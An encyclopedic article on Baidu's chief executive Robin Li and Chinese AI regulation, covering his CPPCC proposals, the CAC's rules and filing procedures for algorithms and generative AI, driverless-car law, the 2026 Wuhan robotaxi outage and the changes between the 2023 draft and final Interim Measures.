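# Robin Li, Baidu and the making of Chinese AI regulation

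## Baidu, Robin Li and the bodies that make Chinese AI rules

Robin Li (Li Yanhong) is a Chinese computer scientist and businessman who co-founded Baidu in Beijing in 2000 and leads it as chief executive. Baidu runs one of China's main search engines, sells cloud computing, operates the driverless taxi service Apollo Go, and develops the chatbot ERNIE Bot and ERNIE, a family of large language models (programs trained on huge quantities of text to produce text). Chinese regulators hold search companies responsible for what their results show, so Baidu has censored its results for more than two decades and answered to officials when forbidden material got through. It therefore came to generative AI with review staff, filtering software and experience dealing with regulators. That experience only partly applies to chatbots, because they compose new sentences rather than list pages written by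 others that Baidu can remove. Since 2023, Chinese rules have also given the company behind a chatbot the legal responsibility of a content producer.

A company like Baidu deals with AI policy in three ways. Its executives may sit on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), which advises the state but has no binding power. Its products must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, which can have a service suspended. Its engineers may help draft technical standards, which have more force than CPPCC advice but less than CAC decisions.

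### Advice through the CPPCC

The CPPCC's National Committee meets in Beijing each March, alongside the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. *The National People's Congress* (2024), a paper on the website of Harvard's Ash Center, describes a Standing Committee that does the legislative work between annual sessions, and a CPPCC that gives some intellectuals and prominent figures outside the Communist Party a forum for discussion. Shan and Chua note in *The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference and United Front Work* (2024) that the constitution does not designate the CPPCC as a state institution. They place it within "united front work", the Party's effort to keep influential people outside its ranks in line with its aims.

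The CPPCC's *Charter of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024), an English edition of the 2018 text, lists three functions: political consultation, democratic oversight, and taking part in the deliberation of state affairs. Oversight here means comments, criticisms and suggestions. The charter also commits the body to upholding the Party's leadership.

Members serve five-year terms. China's central government, the State Council, says they are chosen through extensive consultation within their sectors, such as science and technology or economics. The encyclopedia article *Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* adds that the Party's Organization Department nominates Party members and its United Front Work Department nominates the rest. The two accounts are compatible. A seat such as the one Li took in 2013 therefore shows that the authorities already thought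 well of its holder, but it is not evidence of independent leverage.

A member's main tool is the proposal. The CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), a set of regulations that draws on the national ones, defines a proposal as a written opinion or suggestion that a member, party or group submits for examination. The examining committee passes each proposal it accepts to a "handling body", which must reply in writing.

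According to the CPPCC's *关于政协十四届四次会议提案审查情况的报告* (2026), its report on that year's proposals, the National Committee had received 5,865 by the evening of 5 March 2026. It accepted 5,005, merged 451 with others and downgraded 409 to "opinions and suggestions". Members, rather than parties and other organisations, wrote about nine in ten of the accepted proposals. A companion report on the previous year gives a reply rate of 99.9 per cent, but a handling body can reply to a proposal without adopting any of it. The companion report credits some proposals with a definite result, such as suggestions on school bullying that departments took up when they revised the relevant laws. It says only that proposals on integrating AI into industry offered "important reference" for planning.

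### Rules and standards

The CAC is a government regulator and, under a second name, the office of a Communist Party commission on cybersecurity. Its AI regulations are departmental rules, which rank below the laws of the National People's Congress and the regulations of the State Council. The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国立法法* (2023), China's Legislation Law, deals with the two tiers separately. Under the State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), a departmental rule may add to the duties of citizens or companies only where a law or an act of the State Council provides a basis, so the CAC's AI rules open with a list of statutes. The rules are binding within those limits, and companies that break them face penalties.

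Standards set out technical requirements and test methods, and committees that include company engineers usually draft them. Chinese law makes some standards mandatory, but most are recommendations, which a company may ignore without breaking the law. In practice, this distinction matters less once a regulator uses a standard as its checklist. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), a practice note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes an example. In June 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures on security assessments for new internet services. The draft had apparently still not taken effect by August 2023, but the assessment system set out in the ministry's industry standards was operating anyway, with substantial requirements. A company that helps write a standard may therefore influence what regulators later check, though it gains no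 vote on the binding rule. Baidu has co-led the national task force on standards for large language models since July 2023.

### Three sets of rules, 2022 to 2023

The first of these rules were the provisions on algorithm recommendation, which the CAC and three other departments issued in December 2021. They took effect in March 2022 and cover companies that use algorithms to deliver information to users in China. Han Kun Law Offices' *汉坤专递* (2026), a survey of Chinese AI regulation, lists five types of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise feeds, rank and select items, search and filter, or schedule and dispatch. The provisions clearly cover search ranking, so they applied to Baidu's core business a year before it had a chatbot. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendation, explain its basic logic, offer a mode for minors and avoid unreasonable price discrimination.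 If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning roughly that it can sway opinion or move people to act, its provider must also file the algorithm with the CAC and carry out a security assessment.

The second set deals with deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for generating or altering text, images, sound or video by algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), in force since 10 January 2023, applies to companies that offer such services and also to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the underlying technology. That matters to a firm like Baidu, which sells its models to other businesses as well as running its own products. Service providers must

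- verify users' real identities before letting them publish anything;
- review both what users type in and what the system produces, by software or by hand;
- keep a library of features for recognising illegal and harmful content, and report such content to the authorities;
- label output that might mislead the public, including the text of a conversational system.

Service providers and technical supporters must file their algorithms if the service can influence opinion or mobilise people. Providers must also carry out a security assessment when they launch a new product or function with that ability. Article 13 requires app stores to check that deep synthesis apps have completed their assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove those that break the rules.

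The third set is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central regulators issued the final text on 10 July 2023, after an April draft for comment, as the Library of Congress reported in *China* (2023). The measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (CAC, 2023), took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface (API). Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public are exempt.

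Article 3 commits the state to give equal weight to development and security, and the duties that follow fall mainly on the provider. It has the responsibility of an online content producer and must prevent output that the law forbids, including incitement to subvert state power, pornography and false information. It must use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information unless the law provides another ground. When it finds illegal output, it must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Regulators may ask for the source, scale and type of the training data, the labelling rules and an explanation of how the algorithm works. Where existing laws set no penalty, regulators may issue a warning or order corrections. A provider may have to suspend the service if it refuses to comply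 or its breach is serious.

### How a filing and an assessment work

Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a single sentence, requires a provider whose generative AI service can influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment under "relevant national provisions" and to file its algorithm under the 2022 algorithm provisions. The rest of the procedure comes from older rules and practice. 解 and 赵 describe the procedure as it stood in August 2023.

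A company first works out whether the duty applies. None of the three sets of rules defines "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", so lawyers refer to a 2018 regulation on security assessments, which lists forums, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming and similar services. Practitioners read the phrase broadly, so a service may qualify if it is open to an unspecified public or lets users comment or post. Calling the product a test version gives little protection once there are many testers, and selling it only to businesses may not help if those businesses offer it to the public.

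The provider then applies through the CAC's online filing system. It first submits information about itself and, once that is cleared, information about the algorithm and the product. The two most important documents are a description of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security and a self-assessment report on the algorithm. They cover the company's internal organisation, management rules and safeguards. The 2022 provisions give the regulator thirty working days to process a filing, but officials often ask for corrections or additional material, and in 2023 the process usually took two to three months.

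The security assessment is harder to describe, because three authorities had separate claims to it:

| Authority | Origin of its assessment | How it worked by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | 2017 rules on new technology in online news | The company assesses itself, then asks the national or provincial office to organise an assessment |
| Police | 2018 regulation issued jointly with the CAC | The company assesses itself and submits the report through a police platform |
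| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Guidelines from 2016 and later industry standards | Telecoms and internet companies assess new services against the standards |

Beyond the model, assessors looked at staffing, data security and operations, and then at particular functions such as account management and the review of posted information. No detailed guidance for generative AI existed when the Interim Measures took effect.

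The public sees little of this. The application form has a separate field for information the provider proposes to make public, and the Interim Measures require assessors and inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential. The CAC publishes lists of completed filings in batches. Its first deep synthesis list, in June 2023, contained 41 algorithms. A company on such a list must display its filing number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information.

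Filing is formally a notification, but in practice it is close to approval. Under the 2022 provisions, a company must file within ten working days after a service begins, which implies that it may launch first. The Interim Measures also keep filing separate from the administrative licence that Article 23 requires providers to obtain where another law demands one. However, officials can send an application back, and they decide when it is complete. The security assessment happens alongside the filing. App stores have to check for the result, and a chatbot they refuse to carry loses much of its audience. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. In its notice to developers, the operator referred to missing licences, so at least one app store operator had stopped treating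 the requirement as a formality. ERNIE Bot, which waited five months for its full public release, is better evidence of how far the CAC itself insisted on completion before launch.

### The register in 2026

Article 17 mentions only the filing of algorithms, but the CAC has since added a register of generative AI services under the Interim Measures. A provider applies through its local CAC office and completes the filing at the national one. An app that only calls a model already on the register goes through a lighter process, registration, which the local office handles alone. Baidu's local office is in Beijing, where officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then the city had 216 filed models, more than anywhere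 else in the country.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the latest national count on 20 November in its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, up from 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). That is 497 more filed services in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Apps already online must name the model they use and show its filing or registration number. Enforcement has also grown. By July 2026, the first stage of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

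Two newer sets of rules make small changes to the procedure. Trial measures on ethics review, in force since March 2026, require outside experts to review certain high-risk projects, including algorithms that can steer public consciousness. Han Kun Law Offices note that a system that has already completed its filing may skip this step if the filing included an ethics review. The other set covers AI that imitates a human personality and offers users continuing emotional interaction. The CAC and four other departments announced it on 10 April 2026, as GMT8 Press reported in *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), and it took effect in July. Providers must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC office when they launch, when new technology substantially changes the service, or when they reach one million registered or 100,000 monthly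 users. Ordinary question-answering tools and work assistants are exempt if they do not offer continuing emotional interaction. The September and October filings included the first service listed under this heading in the CAC's notices.

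## Li's proposals as a member of the national advisory body, 2013 to 2023

Li joined the CPPCC's National Committee in 2013 as one of 2,237 members and served two five-year terms. In February 2013, the Taipei Times reported that Willy Lam, a specialist in Chinese politics at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, had called the body "still a talking shop" and a way for the Party to hand out rewards. Li made a proposal on AI or driverless cars at every annual session from 2015 to 2022.

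### "China Brain" and open platforms, 2015 to 2018

In a speech on 9 March 2015, Li asked the state to pay for "China Brain", a national project to speed up AI research. According to Huanqiu's *李彦宏吁设“中国大脑”计划* (2015), he modelled it on the American Manhattan, Apollo and Human Genome projects. Its core would be a shared platform of several hundred thousand servers, where companies and laboratories could get data, tune models and build applications. He also wanted research teams to compete for support, instead of officials picking the winners beforehand. The proposed fields included speech recognition, driverless cars, medical diagnosis, and robots for military and civilian use. Perez reports in *'China brain' project seeks military funding as Baidu makes artificial intelligence plans* that Li told reporters the armed forces were welcome to join, since they had money and wanted the technology.

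The State Council released its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, more than two years later. The plan also treats AI as a strategic opportunity that China must seize before its rivals (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Of all Li's proposals, this one has the best claim to have come before state policy. But Li cited American defence research and the European Union's Human Brain Project as precedents, and Chinese officials could study both without his help. The plan's opening attributes it to the requirements of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, a stock formula that doesn't show whether outsiders influenced it.

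Li's other proposal in 2015 was more modest. Many cities barred companies from running online appointment services for hospitals, and he wanted hospitals to open their booking systems to these companies (Meng, 2015, *Robin Li's proposal focuses on healthcare and technology*).

By March 2017, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning ministry, was already running a three-year AI programme with the science ministry. It had just chosen Baidu to lead a national laboratory for deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Li now asked for preferential policies, data sharing and project support. According to *Harness AI to help tackle tough issues, says Baidu's Li* (He, 2017), the proposal "echoed" the national push. Li's examples were a face-recognition system linked to a national database of missing children, and traffic lights that adjust to the traffic.

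In 2018 Li made four proposals. In one, he asked for funding and tax breaks for companies that open their AI platforms to outside developers. Baidu ran such platforms, including Apollo for self-driving cars, so it stood to benefit directly. In another, he asked for lower taxes on companies in Xiong'an, a new city the government was building near Beijing. Li also told reporters that over the next five years he would look for topics outside IT and the internet, according to China Daily's *Robin Li seeks support for AI open platform at two sessions* (2018). In 2019 all three of his proposals were about AI.

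### AI ethics, 2018 to 2020

Li set out four ethical principles for AI in 2018. AI should be safe and controllable. It should give people more equal access to technology. It should teach people and help them improve, rather than surpass and replace them. Its ultimate aim should be to bring people more freedom and possibility.

In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a US-led association of companies and civil society groups that works on good practice in AI. The Partnership on AI (2018) said Baidu would join its working groups on safety-critical AI, fairness and transparency, and AI's effects on labour. Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said safety, fairness and transparency should not be "an afterthought".

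Li raised AI ethics at the CPPCC in March 2019, first in a written proposal and then in a speech to a plenary meeting on 10 March. China Daily's *AI ethics to come into focus as technology develops* (2019) gives the fullest English account. Li said that machines would soon help people make decisions and partly replace them in doing so, and that people were therefore asking whether AI was safe and controllable, and who was responsible when a human and a machine acted together. He also warned that combining personal details with records of behaviour could improve services but put privacy at risk. He said China led in AI research and applications but had barely begun to discuss the ethics.

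Li proposed that government departments bring together experts from several disciplines, AI companies, industry users and the public to do research and "top-level design", the Chinese policy term for planning from the centre. They would set principles on security, privacy and fairness, write guidelines and evaluate problems, while taking the industry's growth into account.

Leading companies would then set an example by building the principles into product design and daily operations and sharing what they learned. Li named information recommendation, autonomous driving and virtual reality as fields where they should do this. Baidu had businesses in the first two. China Daily's account mentions no inspector, deadline or penalty, so the proposal relied on companies setting an example rather than on legal obligations.

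Finally, Li said China should help write global principles and identify areas where AI should be restricted. He said China could contribute the "people-oriented" strand of its traditional culture.

Li's main point was already state policy. His speech cited the 2017 national plan, which had set 2020 as the date for ethical standards in some fields. He then listed his four principles from 2018, but attributed them to "some domestic enterprises" without naming Baidu. He therefore mostly added a view of how the work should be done, with the government taking the lead and large companies having a recognised role.

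During the same session Li said that people need not worry about AI surpassing and dominating humans, because the technology had not reached that stage "and never will", as China Daily's *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (2019) paraphrased him. That account includes no argument from him for "never". The remark is compatible with his speech, in which he said that machines already beat people at certain tasks, because a machine can do a task better than people without dominating them. It helps to explain why his proposal dealt with privacy, fairness and responsibility and made no provision for AI that escapes human control.

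Baidu's membership of the Partnership on AI lasted less than two years. In June 2020 Wired reported that the company had left, citing the cost of membership and financial pressure. Knight, in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, placed the departure in the context of worsening relations between the US and China. The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, also attributed the departure to Baidu's weaker financial outlook and said that the company hoped to return in 2021, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020). Money is the only reason either party gave on record, and the political explanation comes from observers. The financial reason is weak for a company of Baidu's size, though the pandemic had by then hit many firms' budgets.

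### Transport, health records and personal data, 2019 to 2021

In his second proposal of 2019, Li asked for rules on sharing traffic data, faster work on standards for vehicles that communicate with roadside equipment, and smart traffic lights and parking, first in suitable cities and then nationwide. Fan (2019) noted in *Baidu chief calls for intelligent transportation solutions* that Baidu was trying to commercialise self-driving technology and held more than 50 licence plates for such vehicles. In his third proposal, Li asked the National Health Commission to plan how hospitals manage electronic medical records and to explore AI uses for the data.

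In 2020 Li addressed transport again. He also asked the government to let people opt out of the storage of personal information that the authorities had collected during the COVID-19 outbreak, as Sixth Tone reported. Unlike most of his proposals, this request had no obvious commercial benefit for Baidu.

Li's 2021 proposals were closer to Baidu's own business. Besides driverless cars, he recommended smart devices for the care of old people, freer movement of information between internet platforms, and more AI teaching in universities and vocational schools. He argued for these proposals in an interview, *Baidu CEO on how technology is changing the world* (Zhao, 2021), where he also promoted Baidu's smart speaker, saying that thousands of families regarded it as one of their own. Baidu's search engine also stood to gain if rival platforms stopped blocking access to their content.

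### Driverless cars: from request to permit

Driverless cars are a better test of Li's influence, because his requests were specific and the later official decisions have dates. He included self-driving technology in his "China Brain" list in 2015 and devoted a separate proposal to it in March 2016. Gao (2016) reported in *Baidu's Li asks for govt attention on auto-driving sector* that Li wrote that most existing laws did not fit self-driving vehicles and that the government should draw up a national roadmap. Xinhua's *Internet businessman proposes support for driverless cars* (2016) adds that he wanted financial support for joint research by car makers and internet companies.

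Two years later he asked for a national investment fund, clear criteria for operating self-driving vehicles, and licences for companies that met the criteria. He said that more than twenty US states had passed laws on self-driving vehicles, while in China only Beijing and Shanghai had even testing rules. In 2021 he called for their large-scale commercial use.

Li's 2022 proposal was the most detailed. He wanted the central government to help local authorities allow self-driving cars without a safety driver, an employee who sits in the car ready to take over. He also asked for a faster revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law and for rules on "L4" cars, which can drive without a human in most conditions. China Daily's *Baidu head stresses innovation in autonomous driving policies* (2022) quotes his argument that the first country to commercialise the technology on a large scale "will gain an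 upper hand in international competition".

Five months later Wuhan and another large city allowed Baidu to carry passengers in cars with no driver or safety supervisor. At the end of 2022 Baidu received a licence for driverless tests in Beijing (Wang and Yu, *Baidu's Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), and in March 2023 the city allowed it to offer driverless rides to the public.

Government policy and competition among cities explain the permits that followed Li's proposals more simply than his influence does. The city of Beijing had issued China's first rules for road tests in 2017. In 2021 it opened a special policy zone, which went on to issue rules for driverless tests and commercial pilots, according to 北京市经济和信息化局's *北京市十六届人大一次会议第0159号建议的答复意见*, an official reply to a member of the city's legislature. Eleven national ministries had already set 2025 as the target for selling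 highly autonomous vehicles for use in certain circumstances. Baidu could also deal directly with the cities competing for the industry. It probably needed the CPPCC less for permits than for changes to national law, which no city could make.

That law took much longer, and a full revision went to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress for its first reading only on 25 August 2026. The text was open for public comment three days later. The amendments of 2007, 2011 and 2021 had changed only individual clauses, but the new draft contains a separate chapter on self-driving cars. China Youth Daily's *道路交通安全法首次大修* (2026) quotes the law professor Zheng Zhifeng, who says that the draft would be the first Chinese law to recognise such cars as legal. Most of Li's 2022 requests have some counterpart in the new chapter, which Beijing News' *道路交通安全法拟修订* (2026) describes in detail.

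| Li's request in March 2022 | Later official action |
|---|---|
| Cars without safety drivers | City permits, including Wuhan (August 2022) and Beijing (March 2023) |
| Revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law | Draft revision, first reading in August 2026 |
| Market access for L4 cars | Under the draft, a car must pass a test of its compliance with road rules and be registered |
| Insurance rules | The draft extends compulsory accident insurance to self-driving cars and leaves the details to the State Council |
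| Rules for handling accidents | The draft lets police obtain the car's data and send it to qualified examiners |

The draft also places a heavier burden on companies than Li had proposed. If a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible, and a company that blamed something other than the self-driving system would have to prove it. Companies would also have to guarantee road safety, cybersecurity and data security, and could not exaggerate what their cars can do. Legal Daily's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026) lists balancing development and security as the first of the draft's guiding ideas. Li's request for a legal basis is close to being met, more than four years after he made it.

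### The Wuhan outage and Li's safety claim

Baidu's taxi service had its worst known failure between the permits and the draft law. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic across Wuhan, some on elevated roads. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, an independent record, lists 100 or more stopped cars and notes that police reported no injuries. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary written a hundred days later, gives a figure of 80 to 100 and describes several rear-end collisions. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, and the car's help button and screen phone brought no rescue.

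According to the same commentary, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" routine that stops a car when it cannot continue safely. Stopping makes sense for a single car on a quiet street, but it is dangerous when a whole fleet does it at once on main roads. However, police gave only a preliminary finding of a system fault, and as of early September Baidu had not published the cause or its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

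Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day. In April the central government stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Three agencies had met officials from cities with driverless services and called for self-reviews. Companies could not add robotaxis, start pilots or enter new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but in July *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents de Wuhan* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that permits were available again after a suspension of several months. Apollo Go reappeared in three Wuhan districts in early August, mostly on suburban roads away from the crowded centre.

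On 16 June drafters finished a mandatory national standard for self-driving systems that would require a car to handle a lost connection without help from remote staff. The requirement addresses exactly what failed in the outage eleven weeks earlier, but that is very little time to draft a national standard, so the work probably began before the outage. The state was limiting Baidu's main driverless business at short notice, regardless of what Li had asked for at March sessions.

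Li was still promoting robotaxis on 17 November 2026, when he told business leaders at the APEC CEO Summit that the safety record of those in service was about ten times as good as that of human drivers, as 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026) reported. The headline of Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) applies the figure to Baidu's own service. 凤凰网 reports that this service had reached 30 cities and driven more than 390 million kilometres by the end of October, but does not give the number of crashes or say which human drivers were used for the comparison.

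Independent data do not provide a crash rate per kilometre. The AI Incident Database lists reported events, including an alleged collision between a Baidu robotaxi and a pedestrian, but a rate cannot be calculated from such a list. A crash rate would also leave out much of what went wrong in Wuhan, where the main harm was stranded passengers and blocked roads. The tenfold figure is best read as a claim by Li, whose company sells the rides.

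### Did Beijing adopt what Li proposed?

When Li lost his seat, Bloomberg wrote that he and Pony Ma, the chairman of the internet company Tencent, "had championed key policies that Beijing later went on to adopt". The article does not name these policies. It also describes both men as members of the legislature, though Li sat only on the advisory body.

Li's proposals came before government policy on "China Brain" and on the traffic law, which he called out of date ten years before the draft revision. In his 2017 proposal and on AI ethics, he was repeating aims that the state had already announced. Even where Li came first, the claim that he influenced policy lacks support. Press accounts report what he asked for each March but not how the ministries replied. Without those replies, it is unclear whether his early proposals changed minds in government or only anticipated what officials were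 already planning.

Several of Li's proposals would have helped Baidu, including state money for AI research, tax breaks for open platforms and licences for driverless taxis. He said little about rules that might cost the company money, though the opt-out for epidemic data was a notable exception. The proposals may still have been sincere. Sixth Tone observed in 2019 that technology founders' proposals tended to reflect both their companies' positions and their wider visions for their industries.

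### Off the list in 2023

On 18 January 2023 the authorities published the names of the 2,172 members of the next CPPCC. The list did not include Li, William Ding, founder of the games company NetEase, or Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search engine Sogou. The Communications Today headline *Big Tech moguls step down from China's top political advisory body* implies that the men chose to leave. Bloomberg took their absence as a sign of lingering distrust of private enterprise after a two-year campaign against technology companies, and of a turn towards computer chips in the contest with the United States.

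The new lists fit the second half of Bloomberg's reading better than the first. Chen Tianshi, chairman of the AI chip company Cambricon, joined the CPPCC, and Lei Jun of the electronics maker Xiaomi had a seat in the legislature. Both men run private companies, so Beijing was not excluding entrepreneurs in general, and Chen's appointment makes it unlikely that Beijing had lost interest in AI. Li had served two full terms, so ordinary turnover may also have played a part, and some former members have come back. Neither Bloomberg nor Yeh's *Beijing reshuffles advisory body ahead of Two Sessions conclave in March* cites an official reason.

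Accounts differ on how much a seat mattered, so it is unclear how much influence Li lost. Bloomberg expected the departures to weaken internet companies' voice in policy, while Yeh called membership largely ceremonial. Li did keep some access to official platforms. According to Jiang in the South China Morning Post, he later published a signed commentary in the Party newspaper People's Daily that presented AI as a driver of growth, in terms that matched the government's "AI Plus" campaign. But he could no longer submit proposals when the new CPPCC first met in March 2023, the same month Baidu launched ERNIE Bot and came to need the CAC's approval.

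## ERNIE Bot from launch to public release, March to August 2023

Baidu unveiled ERNIE Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023, but the general public in China could not download it until five and a half months later. In that time the CAC drafted, revised and brought into force the Interim Measures.

Li introduced the bot with a scripted video, which Fortune (2023) contrasted with his live demonstration of a later version that October. The launch disappointed investors, and Taylor (2023) put the loss in Baidu's market value at $3 billion.

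At first only testers could use ERNIE Bot. Businesses applied through Baidu's cloud division. Its head, Dou Shen, said in mid-May that it had received hundreds of thousands of requests (*BIDU Q1 2023 Earnings Call*, 2023, transcript). In August Li said tens of thousands of cloud customers were testing the bot, so most applicants were probably still waiting. For consumers, Baidu ran trials inside its search engine and its document-sharing site Wenku, and by August it also had a test version of a separate app.

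The CAC published its draft rules on 11 April and took comments until 10 May. On 16 May Li told investors that Baidu had applied for government approval and would release the bot widely once it was approved (TechNode, 2023). He did not say when Baidu had applied. He added that any new technology, product or service had to pass government review and approval before large-scale deployment. The written rules required less, since an algorithm filing is formally only a notification. Baidu was treating the process as a licence before the Interim Measures existed.

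### What Li told investors in May

Li discussed regulation twice on the May call. In his prepared remarks he welcomed the April draft, saying it endorsed home-grown algorithms and deep learning frameworks, the software developers use to build and train models. Baidu owns one of China's main frameworks, PaddlePaddle. Li then said that regulators' early involvement "will raise the bar to entry and we are well-positioned for that".

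Later Kenneth Fong, an analyst at Credit Suisse, asked how much more Baidu would have to invest to comply with the draft. Li gave no figure, but said that Baidu had been in close discussions with regulators while testing the bot and had found the principles of content review "quite similar to those applied to search". He added that Baidu had to make sure the AI would not hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) on "important and sensitive topics".

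He then noted that a large language model is more or less probabilistic, and almost certainly said that the task was "not trivial at all", since he had just given a reason why it is hard. Only the roughest transcript of Baidu's call has that wording. Two others have "not trouble at all", and one of them, Baidu's *百度 (BIDU) 2023 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2023), adds a machine translation into Chinese that makes the task sound easy. A fourth has "not travel at all".

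His comparison with search is also limited for the same reason. Baidu's experience with search helped it know what officials would object to, but helped less with stopping a model from producing such content.

Li did not say which topics were sensitive or who would decide what counted as a hallucination. The April draft listed false information alongside subversion of state power and harm to national unity, so providers had to worry about both political content and factual mistakes. A bot that refuses to answer also avoids hallucinating, so Li's standard gave Baidu a reason to block questions as well as improve answers.

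Later in the same answer, Li returned to Baidu's competitive advantage, saying that companies without experience of providing "appropriate online content", or without a record of working closely with regulators, would face serious difficulties in China. He had already told another analyst that he expected two or three major players to win the market, and that they would need money, technical skill, data and experience with suitable content. Li had an obvious reason to make this case to shareholders, because it presented the burden of censorship as an advantage over newer rivals.

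### The speeches in Tianjin and Qufu

Two days later Li spoke at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin. According to China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023), he said the greatest danger for humanity was stagnation and a lack of invention, not the uncertainty that innovation brings. He also said large models would create jobs rather than reduce them.

Li sounded more cautious on 26 June, at a World Internet Conference meeting in Qufu. The audience included technology executives, scholars and government officials, and AI security was one of the main topics, according to *Building secure, trusted AI* (Ma, 2023). Li called for comprehensive laws, institutions and ethical standards, and said that developers should make risk prevention a priority. He wanted mechanisms that left room to experiment, adapt and correct course, to reach what China Daily (2023) called "a dynamic balance between innovation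 and regulation".

China Daily printed only short summaries of the two speeches, so part of the difference in tone may come from its editing. The positions are compatible in any case. Li accepted regulation throughout, as long as it left companies free to build and release products. Someone can consider stagnation the greater danger and still want safety rules, and the flexible rules he described in Qufu would limit the risk of stagnation.

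Li's remarks in Qufu are harder to reconcile with what he said on the earnings call. Room to experiment and correct mistakes would help a start-up at least as much as it would help Baidu, but Li had told investors that regulation would make life difficult for companies without Baidu's history. Neither summary mentions barriers to entry. Li spoke to the officials in Qufu about the public benefits of good rules, but he had talked to investors about what those rules might do for Baidu's market share.

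### From the April draft to the July text

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Comparing their translation with an English version of the final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), shows how much the CAC changed the draft in three months.

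| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public; research and internal use are exempt (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
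| Correcting a model | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means (Art. 15) | Act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline (Art. 14) |
| Profiling | No profiling of users from what they type or how they use the service (Art. 11) | No specific ban; providers must not collect unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) |
| Assessment and filing | Before offering any service to the public (Art. 6) | For services that can influence opinion or mobilise people; no timing given (Art. 17) |
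| Fines under the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None, but regulators can still suspend a service (Art. 21) |
| Innovation | Support for home-grown algorithms and frameworks (Art. 3) | Equal weight for development and security, plus support for chips, shared computing power and public training data (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) |

The change in coverage may be smaller than it looks in English. The Chinese sentence in the draft can also mean developing or using generative AI products in order to serve the public, in which case the final text only spelled out an exemption that the draft already implied. Either way, Baidu could now be certain that it could train models and use them internally without treating each one as a regulated service. It was less clear how the rules applied to its sales to other businesses, because both versions treat a company that supplies a model through an API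 as a provider, but the exemption applies if nobody offers the result to the public.

The new wording on accuracy probably mattered most. Developers cannot guarantee that a large language model will produce only true statements, for the reason Li had given investors. Read literally, the April draft would have put ERNIE Bot in breach the first time it got a fact wrong. The final text requires effective measures, which a company can take and document even though some errors will remain. The same applies to training data, since Baidu could filter and sample the vast amount of material it had gathered with its search engine but could not vouch for all of it.

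The removal of the three-month retraining deadline was a more mixed gain for Baidu. A fixed period is awkward for a company that does not know whether retraining will work, but it also gives the company time. The final text required Baidu to act promptly and, for the first time, to report illegal output to the authorities. But the duty now covered only illegal content, whereas the draft had covered anything that fell short of the measures, including a simple factual mistake.

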